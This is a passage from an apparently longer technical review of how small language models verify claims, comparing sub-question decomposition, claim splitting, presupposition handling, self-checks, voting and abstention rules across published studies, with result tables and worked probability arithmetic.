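|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle (123) | 16% / 36% / 37% | 12% / 37% / 33% | 21% / 40% / 48% |
| Mintaka (298) | 41% / 56% / 51% | 25% / 40% / 34% | 33% / 55% / 58% |
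| HotpotQA (274) | 24% / 28% / 24% | 22% / 23% / 16% | 25% / 26% / 28% |
| CRAG (163) | 25% / 33% / 25% | 20% / 24% / 22% | 28% / 36% / 42% |
| FRAMES (293) | 12% / 19% / 14% | 12% / 24% / 25% | 9% / 17% / 19% |
| MuSiQue (282) | 13% / 20% / 14% | 12% / 14% / 15% | 9% / 16% / 16% |

Llama's accuracy on Bamboogle started at 21.3% and rose by 18.5 points with one prompt and by 26.7 points with separate calls. On HotpotQA, its gains were only 1.0 and 2.2 points, or about three and six questions, which could easily be noise. Qwen3's accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 5.3 points with separate calls.

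Separate calls gave Llama its best result on all six collections but gave Mistral its best result only on Bamboogle, so they were not generally better than one prompt. They also have a drawback that the Chain-of-Verification results do not show. A model given only "When was Keith Parkinson born?" cannot detect that Parkinson is the wrong person. Putting all the sub-questions in one prompt does not guarantee that the model will detect the error, either. In one of Madhwal and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given such a prompt to find the birth date of the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier*. It named Parkinson instead of Larry Elmore and gave Parkinson's birth date, although it had given the correct date when asked directly.

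Some of the gains may not come from the sub-questions. The one-prompt version included worked examples, while the direct prompt had none and demanded a one-line answer. A fairer comparison would have used a prompt that let the model reason freely before answering. These figures do not show whether sub-questions help more than free reasoning, though they might, especially in small models.

### Facts a model has and facts it lacks

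Sub-questions help most when the model has the facts but fails to organize them. Madhwal and colleagues give an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to find the difference in career home runs between two baseball players whom the question described but did not name. When asked directly, it answered 142. With sub-questions, it identified Willie Mays and Jackie Robinson, recalled totals of 660 and 141, and correctly subtracted them to get 519.

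If one of those facts had been missing, a better plan would not have supplied it. Suppose a model has each fact with a probability of 70%, independently of the others. It will have all the facts needed for 49% of two-step questions and 24% of four-step ones, and even perfect decomposition cannot beat those rates except through lucky guesses. This limit probably explains much of the difference between collections, since small models are less likely to have facts about obscure subjects such as the cover artist of a particular game.

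The largest models gain little because they already combine facts well. GPT-5.1 scored 84.6% on Bamboogle when asked directly and about 3 points more with one prompt, but separate calls lowered its MuSiQue score by 7.8 points. When the direct and one-prompt answers of GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed, both were wrong about 67% of the time. Madhwal and colleagues do not give this figure for small models.

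### Abstaining when the answers disagree

Disagreement can still be a useful warning. If a model knows the answer, it should give the same one however the user asks, while invented answers are more likely to vary. Madhwal and colleagues therefore propose asking the question directly and again through sub-questions, then keeping the direct answer if the two results agree and answering "I don't know" if they differ.

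The researchers score this rule as a detector of wrong direct answers. Precision is the share of rejected answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the rule rejected. The table gives results for the one-prompt version, along with the share of direct answers that were wrong to begin with. (A few of the Qwen3 figures are calculated from other published scores.)

| Model | Questions | Wrong to begin with | Precision | Recall |
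|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Bamboogle | 84% | 94% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | MuSiQue | 87% | 93% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bamboogle | 79% | 93% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MuSiQue | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Qwen3 8B | Bamboogle | 88% | 96% | 90% |
| Qwen3 8B | MuSiQue | 88% | 91% | 91% |

These figures look excellent, but most of the precision comes from the models' high error rates. Rejecting every Qwen3 answer on MuSiQue would give a precision of 88% and a recall of 100%. Its F1 score would be 0.94, higher than the rule's 0.91. (The figures for Mistral on Bamboogle are also doubtful. They imply that the rule rejected about 39% of the answers, but according to another of the published results, the two answers disagreed 77% of the time.)

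AUROC is a fairer measure because a rule can't raise it by rejecting every answer. Here it is the probability that the rule rates a wrong answer as more suspect than a correct one. For Qwen3 8B, the rule's AUROC averaged about 0.75 over the six collections, compared with 0.68 for asking the model "Are you sure?" and 0.60 for inviting it to say "I don't know". The rule does detect errors, but it used 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct question, while "Are you sure?" used 1.3 times as many.

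Agreement between a model's direct and decomposed answers is a much weaker sign of correctness in small models than in large ones. Among the correct direct answers, Madhwal and colleagues divide the number that agree with the decomposed answer by the number that do not. This ratio is about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Mintaka, but 0.6 for Qwen3 8B on MuSiQue.

Agreement between the two answers can still be a good sign when the ratio is below 1. Qwen3's two answers agreed on only 13% of the MuSiQue questions, but the direct answer was right about 34% of the time when they agreed, compared with 8% when they disagreed and 12% overall. Accepting only the answers that agree would still leave about two out of three accepted answers wrong, perhaps because a small model can make the same mistake with both methods.

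The rule can also discard good answers. For Qwen3 8B on Bamboogle, the published figures correspond to roughly these results per 100 questions:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Answer from sub-questions in one prompt | 37 | 63 | 0 |
| Direct answer, if the two agree | 10 | 8 | 82 |

In many of the disagreements, answering the sub-questions had corrected the direct answer, and the rule replaced the correction with "I don't know". The rule is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a correct one.

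Using the rule also requires good sub-questions. Qwen 2.5 72B produced usable ones for 103 of 120 questions, but the researchers did not test whether an 8B model could. A user with only a small model may have to write the sub-questions themselves.

These results also all come from open questions. Two invented dates rarely match, but two random choices between "true" and "false" match half the time. Suppose a model checks 100 claims twice, giving the correct verdict both times on 30 and answering the rest at random, independently each time. Its two verdicts will agree on about 65 claims, and about 17 of the agreed verdicts will be wrong. A bias towards one label would make the random verdicts agree even more often. For verification questions, comparing the facts behind the verdicts, such as the two birthplaces, is therefore safer than comparing the verdicts themselves.

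### Questions that take something for granted

A sub-question can introduce an error by presupposing something false. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) uses the claim that a Bollywood film won the Oscar in 1928. The obvious sub-question, "Which Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928?", assumes that a Bollywood film won and that there was an Oscar that year, but the first ceremony was in 1929. Open questions are especially prone to this. A model that answers "When did Queen form in Manchester?" with a year has accepted the false location.

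Their method first has a model split the claim into questions, then rewrites each question to remove its assumptions:

- Was there an Oscar in 1928?
- If so, did any Bollywood film win it?
- If so, which one?

The model then reads the claim, the evidence and all the questions in one prompt, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

Roy Dipta and Ferraro tested whether this also makes verdicts depend less on the wording of the prompt. They tried three prompts, two of which contained nearly the same instructions in a different order. The claims came from two collections, BioNLI, which is biomedical, and WiCE, which is based on Wikipedia. None of the models was small. The table shows the difference between the best and worst prompt in percentage points of balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims.

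| Model and claims | No questions | Ordinary questions | Questions without presuppositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B, BioNLI | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 32B, BioNLI | 4.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| QwQ 32B, 300 BioNLI claims | 4.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| o4-mini, 300 BioNLI claims | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| QwQ 32B, WiCE | 7.3 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| o4-mini, WiCE | 4.9 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The questions clearly reduce sensitivity to the prompt, but removing their presuppositions doesn't add to this effect and usually weakens it. Compared with ordinary questions, questions without presuppositions raised balanced accuracy on BioNLI by up to 3.5 points but lowered it in four of six comparisons on WiCE. These results don't fit Roy Dipta and Ferraro's conclusion that removing presuppositions consistently improves performance. On FEVER, whose claims average eight words, the whole method brought no significant improvement.

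Having a model answer the questions before the final verdict lowered balanced accuracy in five of six comparisons, probably because wrong answers misled the model that gave the verdict. When the evidence is already in the prompt, listing questions to consider may be more useful than supplying answers.

Judging the presuppositions is a further problem for a small model. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested models on 300 true and 300 false presuppositions based on Wikidata, first from memory and then with four retrieved passages. Each cell gives the share of false presuppositions the model rejected, followed by the share of true ones it accepted.

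| Model | From memory | With four passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96% / 23% | 95% / 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% / 26% | 97% / 32% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 96% / 15% | 82% / 42% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 98% / 9% | 95% / 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 92% / 74% | 95% / 68% |

The small models rejected nearly everything when judging from memory, and they still rejected more than half of the true presuppositions when given passages. Such a model might well answer "no" to "Was there an Oscar in 1928?", but it might also answer "no" if asked about 1958.

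Most questions have no false presupposition, so wrong flags can outnumber correct ones. In a sample of 100 questions that users had asked chatbots, Wang and colleagues found a false presupposition in about 13. At that rate, Llama 3 8B with four passages would correctly flag about 12 questions out of 100 and wrongly flag about 48. When the researchers weighted their results to match this rate, simply answering the question gave the best overall score, although it rarely caught a false presupposition.

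With a small model, the user can avoid most of this trouble by writing sub-questions without hidden assumptions. For example, "Where did Queen form?" doesn't assume that the band formed in Manchester, so the user doesn't need to check that separately. If a sub-question depends on a doubtful premise, the user can look the premise up, because a "no" from the model is weak evidence that the premise is false.

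## Splitting a claim into sub-claims

In claim decomposition, a program splits a claim into shorter statements, gets a verdict on each, and combines the verdicts into one. This differs from using sub-questions, which divide the work of finding an answer. Most studies of claim decomposition supply evidence, because the parts of a claim often depend on different sentences or documents.

### Five stages and their errors

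*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Twitter. A user reported that a Germanwings Airbus with 148 people on board had crashed in southern France while flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. News articles gave 144 passengers and six crew, a total of 150, so only the number was wrong. The table follows this claim through the usual five stages, with a hypothetical error at each.

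| Stage | What should happen | A typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Split the claim | The splitter writes four parts: a Germanwings jet crashed, it had 148 people on board, it crashed in southern France, and it was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. | The splitter leaves out the number, so the only false part escapes the check. |
| Make each part understandable alone | "The Germanwings jet that crashed in southern France had 148 people on board." | "It had 148 people on board", which could be about any flight. |
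| Match evidence to each part | The number gets the sentence about 144 passengers and six crew. | The number gets a sentence about 16 schoolchildren on the flight. |
| Judge each part | The number is "refuted", since 144 + 6 = 150, and the other parts are "supported". | The passage mentions only the French Alps, and the model answers "not enough information" for southern France. |
| Combine the verdicts | The final verdict gives each part its proper weight. | One wrong detail turns the whole report of a crash into "refuted". |

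Errors in splitting a claim are easy to overlook because each part may read well on its own. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." A splitter may keep only the statement that Babbage was a mathematician, add that he was a dancer, or leave "philosopher and food critic" as one part. Dropping "French" would hide an error, since Babbage was English. An added part can cause a true claim to be rejected.

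Wanner and colleagues also ran several splitting methods on the same computer-written biographies. Depending on the method, the number of parts that the original text supported ranged from 20 to 42 per biography, and the share of parts that a checker judged correct also changed. There is no agreed number of parts to aim for. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of parts for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT split more finely in 48 of those 66.

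### The rule that every part must hold

A common way to combine the verdicts is to accept a claim only if the checker accepts every part. If a true claim has five parts and the checker judges each correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it will accept the claim only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time.

If one part is false, the checker accepts the claim only if it misses that part and accepts the other four. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 7%, so the checker rejects the claim about 93% of the time. But it flags the false part and nothing else in only 59% of cases. In most of the others, the user will see a true part flagged.

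More generally, with n parts and an accuracy of p on each, the average of these two success rates is

(1 + pⁿ⁻¹ × (2p − 1)) / 2.

The figures in the table are based on an assumed accuracy of 90% per part, except in the last column, which gives the accuracy per part needed for an average of 80%.

| Parts | True claims accepted | Claims with one false part rejected | Average | Accuracy needed for an average of 80% |
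|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 81% | 91% | 86% | 85% |
| 3 | 73% | 92% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 59% | 93% | 76% | 92% |
| 11 | 31% | 97% | 64% | 96% |

Splitting therefore improves this average only if the parts are much easier to judge than the whole. A checker that gets 80% of whole claims right has to get 92% of the parts right to do as well on five-part claims.

Abstentions accumulate in the same way. If the checker has a 5% chance of abstaining on each of five parts, it will abstain on at least one part in about 23% of claims (1 − 0.95⁵). This mainly affects true claims, because a single undecided part prevents the answer "supported". A claim with a false part can still get the right verdict, because one refuted part refutes the whole claim.

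Real errors are not independent. The parts of a claim share a splitter, a checker and often a passage, so one bad passage can cause several wrong verdicts. In the five-part example, the checker would accept 90% of true claims if the errors always occurred together and 50% if they never did, so 59% is near the pessimistic end. Similarly, the share of claims with an abstention could be from 5% to 25%.

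The checker may also be better at judging true parts than false ones, or the reverse. If it accepts 95% of true parts and rejects 85% of false ones, it will accept 77% of true five-part claims and reject 88% of those with one false part. If it instead accepts 85% of true parts and rejects 95% of false ones, the results are 44% and 97%. Most parts of most claims are true, so this rule works especially badly with a checker that tends to reject or abstain. Qwen3 8B, for example, accepted only 63% of the supported claims in Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues' test. If it did no better on individual parts, it would accept about 40% of true two-part claims.

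The strict rule is sometimes wrong for the task. It would reject the Germanwings tweet, which the annotators labelled true because the crash mattered more than the exact number of people. Akhter and colleagues instead told the model to weigh the parts by importance. That suits breaking news, but it gives a small model one more judgment to make.

### Gains and noise

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) describes a trade-off in which shorter claims are easier to verify but splitting introduces noise. This helps explain why earlier studies found that splitting sometimes improved results and sometimes worsened them. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) cites the same work as also finding that splitting helps weaker checkers more than stronger ones.

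Later results suggest that splitting claims can make small models less accurate. In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) compared a direct prompt with eight decomposition methods, all using Qwen 2.5 7B, on nine collections of claims with evidence. The direct prompt had an average balanced accuracy of 83.7%, and the decomposition methods had between 75.2% and 81.9%. The direct prompt was also the best untrained method for the 3B model, but a decomposition method was best for the 14B and 32B models.

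Both findings could be right if simpler claims help a weak checker but a weak splitter produces bad sub-claims. A small model that does both jobs would then benefit from the simpler claims but also be hampered by its own splitting errors.

The benefit also depends on whether the model is given the evidence or the evidence still has to be found. In the test in *MiniCheck* (2024), each claim came with a document and typically had two to four parts. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, while multiplying the cost by two to four. *MiniCheck* advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy. In *QuanTemp* (2024), which covers claims about numbers, splitting did help, especially when a claim was partly right and partly wrong. *QuanTemp* attributes this to better evidence retrieval. A search for the whole claim may find a page about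 only one part, while separate searches may find evidence on both.

### Evidence for each part

Akhter and colleagues directly tested the role of evidence, using 399 complex claims from tweets about breaking news. Annotators labelled each of the 1,169 sub-claims and marked the sentences that justified the label. Qwen3 14B then had to decide whether each whole claim was true or false. The researchers left out claims that were unverified as a whole. In some conditions the model saw all the evidence again after every sub-claim, and in others it saw only the sentences marked for that sub-claim.

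| What Qwen3 14B received | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim and all the evidence | 0.564 | 61% |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, all evidence repeated | 0.587 | 61% |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, matched evidence | 0.627 | 66% |
| Sub-claims without labels, all evidence repeated | 0.581 | 63% |
| Sub-claims without labels, matched evidence | 0.549 | 62% |
| Sub-claims with Qwen's own labels, matched evidence | 0.596 | 64% |
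| Sub-claims with Qwen's own labels, all evidence repeated | 0.434 | 44% |

The model clearly did better when it had both matched evidence and the correct label for each sub-claim. Matched evidence alone lowered macro-F1 slightly. The best condition gave the model a lot of help, because people had already judged every sub-claim, but balanced accuracy was still only 66%. This may be partly because a claim's label does not always follow from the labels of its sub-claims.

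Noisy labels lowered balanced accuracy much more when the evidence was repeated, to 44%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. With matched evidence, most of the gain in balanced accuracy remained, although the scores varied considerably between runs and seem to come from a test set of only 240 sub-claims.

Qwen's labels were poor. It found 31% of the false sub-claims, and only 28% of the sub-claims it called false were false. Akhter and colleagues argue that a more cautious labeller does less harm, and compare Qwen, which abstained on 16% of sub-claims, with a trained network that abstained on 35%. The argument is reasonable, but the final results hardly support it, because they were almost the same with both sets of labels: 0.596 and 0.584 with matched evidence, and 0.434 and 0.442 with repeated evidence.

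For two other collections, the researchers had no matched evidence and gave the model unlabelled sub-claims with all the evidence repeated. Macro-F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on one and barely changed on the other. This setup would be the easiest to build with a local model, but it needs a model that can handle long, structured prompts. The researchers first tried Llama 3.1 8B and a 14B version of Phi-4, and dropped both because neither model could do the task in this format.

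### How finely to split

A checker may do best with sub-claims of a particular size. Lu and colleagues measure size by "atomicity", the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in a statement, so one fact has an atomicity of 0 and four facts have 2. Given retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about single facts, while a 3B model trained for fact-checking was most confident about statements containing four.

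Dynamic decomposition adapts the splitting to the checker. A small trained network decides whether to split each statement in two, then does the same for each half. Training rewards the network when the checker's confidence rises, measured by the gap between the probabilities of "true" and "false".

In their abstract, Lu and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 0.12 across checkers, datasets and claim sizes. According to their results section, that gain applies only to two-fact and four-fact claims from Perplexity AI, a search service that answers questions using a language model. They describe the improvement for ChatGPT claims as negligible. For four-fact ChatGPT claims, accuracy fell from an average of about 0.83 with older splitting methods to 0.64, while confidence rose.

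The rule that every part must hold probably explains much of this. Six of the twelve results for the older methods on those ChatGPT claims are 0.835, and five of the twelve on the matching Perplexity claims are 0.392. Different methods are unlikely to get identical scores unless the checker rejected every claim. If so, 83.5% of the ChatGPT claims were false, but only 39.2% of the Perplexity claims were. A method that rejects fewer claims will then score better on Perplexity and worse on ChatGPT, even if it is no better at telling true claims from false ones.

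### Training the splitter

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) trained the model that does the splitting. Llama 3.1 8B first learned from about 13,700 examples written by the 405B version. It then produced several splits of each sentence, and training rewarded those that were in the right format, led a separate 7B checker to the correct verdict, and met a list of quality criteria. The table shows averages over six sets of sentences and longer texts.

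| Splitter | Sub-claims | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with an older prompt (FActScore) | 22.9 | 64.3% |
| Dynamic decomposition | 1.7 | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the new prompt | 7.8 | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with the new prompt | 8.2 | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the new prompt | 8.7 | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 8.1 | 71.4% |

A trained 8B model can thus split claims about as well as a prompted model 50 times its size. However, the best results differ only slightly, and training improved the 8B model by less than three points with the same prompt. Avoiding excessive splitting mattered more. On ChatGPT passages of several sentences, the older prompt produced 17.6 parts on average and a balanced accuracy of 61.6%, compared with 4.3 parts and 81.6% for the trained model. The strict rule applied to these passages, so lower accuracy with more parts is expected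 from the arithmetic.

Some of the extra parts were trivial, such as the statement that a date is a date. A checker will seldom get those wrong, which is another reason accuracy falls more slowly in practice than in the calculation that assumes equal error rates.

Splitting too little also causes errors. Dynamic decomposition, which the researchers ran with a different checker, often left long chatbot answers almost whole. On one set of these answers, the system recognised 94% of the supported ones but only 8% of the unsupported ones. With the trained 8B splitter, the figures were 61% and 50%, which is more even but still close to guessing.

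When Magomere and colleagues replaced the checker with one that the splitter had not trained with, the trained splitter beat the untrained one on four of the six sets. So the training carries over to a new checker to some extent, but not reliably. The study's main gap is that it has no condition without splitting, so it shows which way of splitting works best but not whether splitting is worthwhile.

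Roy Dipta and colleagues do include that comparison. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,464 claims to write sub-questions, answer them from the evidence and then give a verdict. One reward tests whether each question was needed. A larger model predicts the verdict from all the answers, then again with one answer removed:

- If removing the answer makes a correct verdict wrong, the question was necessary and scores 1.
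- If the verdict is correct either way, the question was redundant and scores 0.5.
- If the verdict is wrong either way, the question scores 0.
- If removing the answer corrects the verdict, the question was harmful and scores −1.

The set of questions gets the score of its worst question, so good questions cannot make up for a harmful one. Without this reward, accuracy fell by 4.8 points on two collections not used in training.

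The trained model reached 86.3% on the nine main collections, 2.6 points above the direct prompt. On the two unfamiliar collections it reached 69.8%, compared with 68.5% for the untrained model when asked to reason step by step. However, the training also rewarded correct verdicts, and the researchers did not train the same model to give verdicts directly, so some or all of the gain may come from practice at judging claims.

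### Small checkers on one machine

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a system designed for a consumer graphics card. A language model compressed to 4 bits (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B or Mistral 7B) splits a text into claims. A version of DeBERTa with 435 million parameters then compares each claim with up to 31 pieces of the source document, ranging from the whole document down to a sixteenth of it, and finds the strongest support and the strongest contradiction. The system flags the whole text if, for any claim, the contradiction is at least as strong as the support.

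The table gives results for news summaries, some of which contained hallucinations. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Flags that were correct | Hallucinated summaries caught, per 100 | False alarms for the same 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa on the whole summary | 83% | 52 | 10 |
| HallDetect with Gemma 2 9B | 64% | 96 | 53 |
| HallDetect with Mistral 7B | 63% | 97 | 58 |
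| HallDetect with Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 100 | 72 |

With Gemma, HallDetect caught 44 more hallucinated summaries than the whole-summary check, but also raised 43 more false alarms. It is therefore the better choice if missing a hallucination does at least as much harm as a false alarm. Splitting the summary may not explain all of the gain, because HallDetect also divided up the source document, and Oukelmoun and colleagues did not test the two changes separately.

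Scores varied less between models when a specialised checker did the judging. When the small models judged the summaries themselves, their F1 scores ranged from 0.32 for Llama to 0.59 for Gemma. With HallDetect, the range was 0.73 to 0.77. The researchers say the main weak point is lost references, where a pronoun separated from the name it stands for can make a true statement look like a contradiction. HallDetect's prompt instructs the splitter to copy claims word for word, which prevents it from correcting them but probably makes this problem worse.

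The system in *Knowing When Not to Answer* also uses a language model to split claims and a version of DeBERTa to check them, and it can abstain when its confidence is low. It was tested with two large models, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large, on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with abstracts. When the system answered every question, removing the splitting step raised accuracy from 35% and 37.5% to 55%. When it answered 80% of the questions, its error rate was 47% without splitting and about 66% with it.

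The researchers explain that the system was less certain about an undivided question and therefore abstained earlier. That may be true at a fixed confidence threshold, but it can't explain why the system had a lower error rate without splitting when both versions answered the same share of questions.

The earlier abstention probably comes from how the system calculates confidence. It takes the part with the largest gap between support and contradiction and ignores how uncertain the other parts are. Each additional part can raise this maximum but never lower it, so a question with many parts tends to look more certain. Using the least certain part would be safer. (The study also tested scientific claims, but a version of the system that could only answer "not enough information" scored 100% on them. Every claim in that test must have had the same label, so it reveals little about splitting.)

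### When splitting helps a small model

Splitting helps a small model most when a claim has two to four parts with evidence in different places, and each part can be checked against its own short passage. It also makes sense when missing a false claim is worse than rechecking a true one, or when the user needs to know which part is wrong.

Splitting a claim is likely to do harm when one untrained small model has to split, judge and combine, when every part is given with the same long text, or when the splitter produces a dozen fragments from one sentence. If a single passage covers the whole claim, it is better to start with a direct question.

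Before relying on the strict rule, a user can test the checker on a few dozen parts that are known to be true. If the checker accepts fewer than nine in ten of them, it will probably reject or decline more than a quarter of true three-part claims. The user can also skip the combined verdict and read the verdict on each part. For the Germanwings tweet, the separate verdicts would confirm the crash, the place and the route, and correct the number of people on board.

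## What repeated answers and training add

When improving the prompt no longer helps, a user can ask the model to check its own verdict, ask the same question several times, ask several models, or train a model to abstain. The table gives the number of model calls each option needs.

| Option | Calls per claim | Further cost |
|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 1 | None |
| Self-check | 2 | None |
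| k extra answers from the same model | k + 1 if a program compares the labels, 2k + 1 if the model compares free-text answers | None |
| One answer from each of n models | n | Storage for n models |
| A model trained to abstain | 1, sometimes with a longer reply | Training |

### Asking the model to check itself

In a self-check, the model answers, then reads its answer in a second call and confirms or changes it. Kim's *SIEVE*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested six Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 models of 2 to 31 billion parameters. Each model attempted school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short programming exercises (HumanEval) under four conditions: no check, a plain self-check, a check by the same model in a separate role, and a check by Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a much stronger model.

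The plain self-check did not improve the GSM8K score of any of the six models. Qwen 3.5 4B's score fell by 15.5 percentage points. The smaller drops for Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B could be noise, as could the small gains of some Gemma models on HumanEval.

A check can easily lower the score of a model that is already good at the task. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and its check changes a tenth of the right answers to wrong ones but corrects half of the wrong ones. The model loses nine correct answers and gains five, so its score falls from 90 to 86.

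The strong external checker was not reliable either. It rejected between 0% and 14.4% of the correct GSM8K answers, depending on which model had written them, and accepted up to 89.5% of a Gemma model's wrong answers. (The last figure may rest on very few answers, since 17 out of 19 would give the same percentage.)

Neither task depends much on stored facts. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a second look can find a slip. Closed-book verdicts often fail because the model never learned the fact, which a second look cannot supply. Self-checking may therefore do no better on closed-book claims, but Kim tested neither this nor whether a second look at supplied evidence helps. *T1* (2025) addresses the first point more directly, reporting that small models struggle to verify answers when the task depends on memory, as fact-checking does, even after learning from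 larger checkers.

A self-check can also serve as a confidence score, which lets the user withhold doubtful answers instead of having the model rewrite them. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions, then asked each model whether its answer was correct and recorded the probability of "True". For Qwen 2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for the model's original probability for its answer, averaged over the answer's tokens.

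The gain was much smaller on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and is closer to fact-checking. Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.667, but TinyLlama 1.1B's fell from 0.562 to 0.363, meaning its wrong answers tended to get higher confidence scores than its right ones. Phalod also found that adding up the token log-probabilities instead of averaging them, which needs no second call, often beat the self-check on TruthfulQA.

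### Asking the same question several times

Several answers to one claim let the user take a vote and measure agreement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes rules for accepting an answer from a group of five models only if at least three, four or five of them agree. The same rules work for five answers from one model. The table assumes that each true-or-false verdict has a 70% chance of being right and that errors are independent.

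| Votes needed | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 56% | 94% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 99% |

Real votes help much less, because a model that has learned a wrong fact will tend to repeat it. If it gave the same verdict on a claim every time, coverage would be 100% and selective accuracy 70% in every row. Even different models make related errors, because overlapping training data gives them common biases, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Pavlíček and colleagues held a vote over five passage orders, which took 5.5 calls per claim, and the vote was unanimous on 200 of the 300 claims.

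Voting also lowers accuracy when a model's verdicts are wrong more often than right. If each verdict is right 45% of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts is right 41% of the time.

Repeating a self-check can also improve it. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Gemma 3 4B checked each solution to a logic puzzle several times, and its checks became more accurate as the researchers raised the share of favorable votes needed to accept a solution. Madhwal and colleagues use a related method that also varies the question, comparing direct answers with decomposed ones.

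### Combining small models

Cheung (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models*, combined Qwen2 1.5B and MiniCPM 2.4B to check answers to questions about a Hong Kong retailer's staff handbook. A program split each answer into sentences, and each model read every sentence with the relevant handbook passage. A sentence's score from each model was the probability that the model's reply would begin with "yes". Because one model may say "yes" more readily than the other, Cheung rescaled each model's scores to the same mean and spread before averaging the two. A three-sentence answer needs six calls, but each produces only one token.

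The test used more than 100 sets of questions, passages and answers. Both models easily distinguished correct answers from completely wrong ones. On the harder task of distinguishing correct answers from partly correct ones, such as one with the right opening hours but the wrong days, the combination reached an F1 score of 0.81, which Cheung reports as 11% better than ChatGPT. That is modest, because calling every answer correct would score 0.67 if the two kinds were equally common. Cheung also chose the threshold that gave the best score on the test data, so the score would probably be lower on new data. Judging each answer by its weakest sentence scored only 0.66, so the strict rule that every part must hold did badly here too.

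In *Better Together*, Kletz, Mitrović and colleagues (2025) had five small open models, including the 7B model Osiris, vote on where the error in a sentence was. They built 1,000 sentences by joining a true and a false FEVER claim with "while". One sentence, for example, understates the number of visitors to the Taj Mahal and then correctly names the producer of the film *Reds*. Three prompts asked the models to mark errors, and a fourth asked them to correct the sentence. A claim counted as false if more than half of the votes marked or changed it. The models had no documents to consult.

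| Voters | Calls per sentence | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral, correction prompt | 1 | 72% |
| Ministral, correction prompt and two marking prompts | 3 | 75% |
| Five models, correction prompt | 5 | 73% |
| Five models, the same three prompts | 15 | 67% |

The prompt mattered more than the number of voters. With the remaining marking prompt, Ministral flagged 99% of the false claims but judged only 55% of all claims correctly, because it also flagged most of the true ones. Five models voting with the same prompt judged 60% correctly.

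Judging both claims in a sentence correctly was harder, and the best vote did so for 56% of the sentences. Picking one of the two claims at random and calling it false would succeed for 50%. This comparison is a little unfair because the models were not told that exactly one claim was false, but the vote is still a weak way to locate errors.

Adding weaker models to a strong one can also fail to help. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote among twelve models answered 88.0% of medical questions correctly, compared with 88.3% for the best single model. Even the best committee the researchers could pick after seeing the results reached only 89.4%. They suggest consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain, which also requires fewer model calls.

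### Training on written self-checks

Training can build a self-check into the model's ordinary reply. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained eight models of 2 to 12 billion parameters on written traces with these steps:

1. Answer the question.
2. Write a second question that tests the answer.
3. Answer the second question.
4. Answer the original question again.
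5. Compare the first and last answers, and abstain if they conflict.

In one trace, the model names Eisenhower as US president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared. When asked who was president that year, it answers Truman, then abstains because the two answers conflict. Each model supplied its own answers for the traces, while Gemma 3 27B wrote the test questions and judged whether the answers were consistent. Training on the wrong answers in these traces could teach the model to repeat them, so the researchers left those passages out of the training signal but kept the rest.

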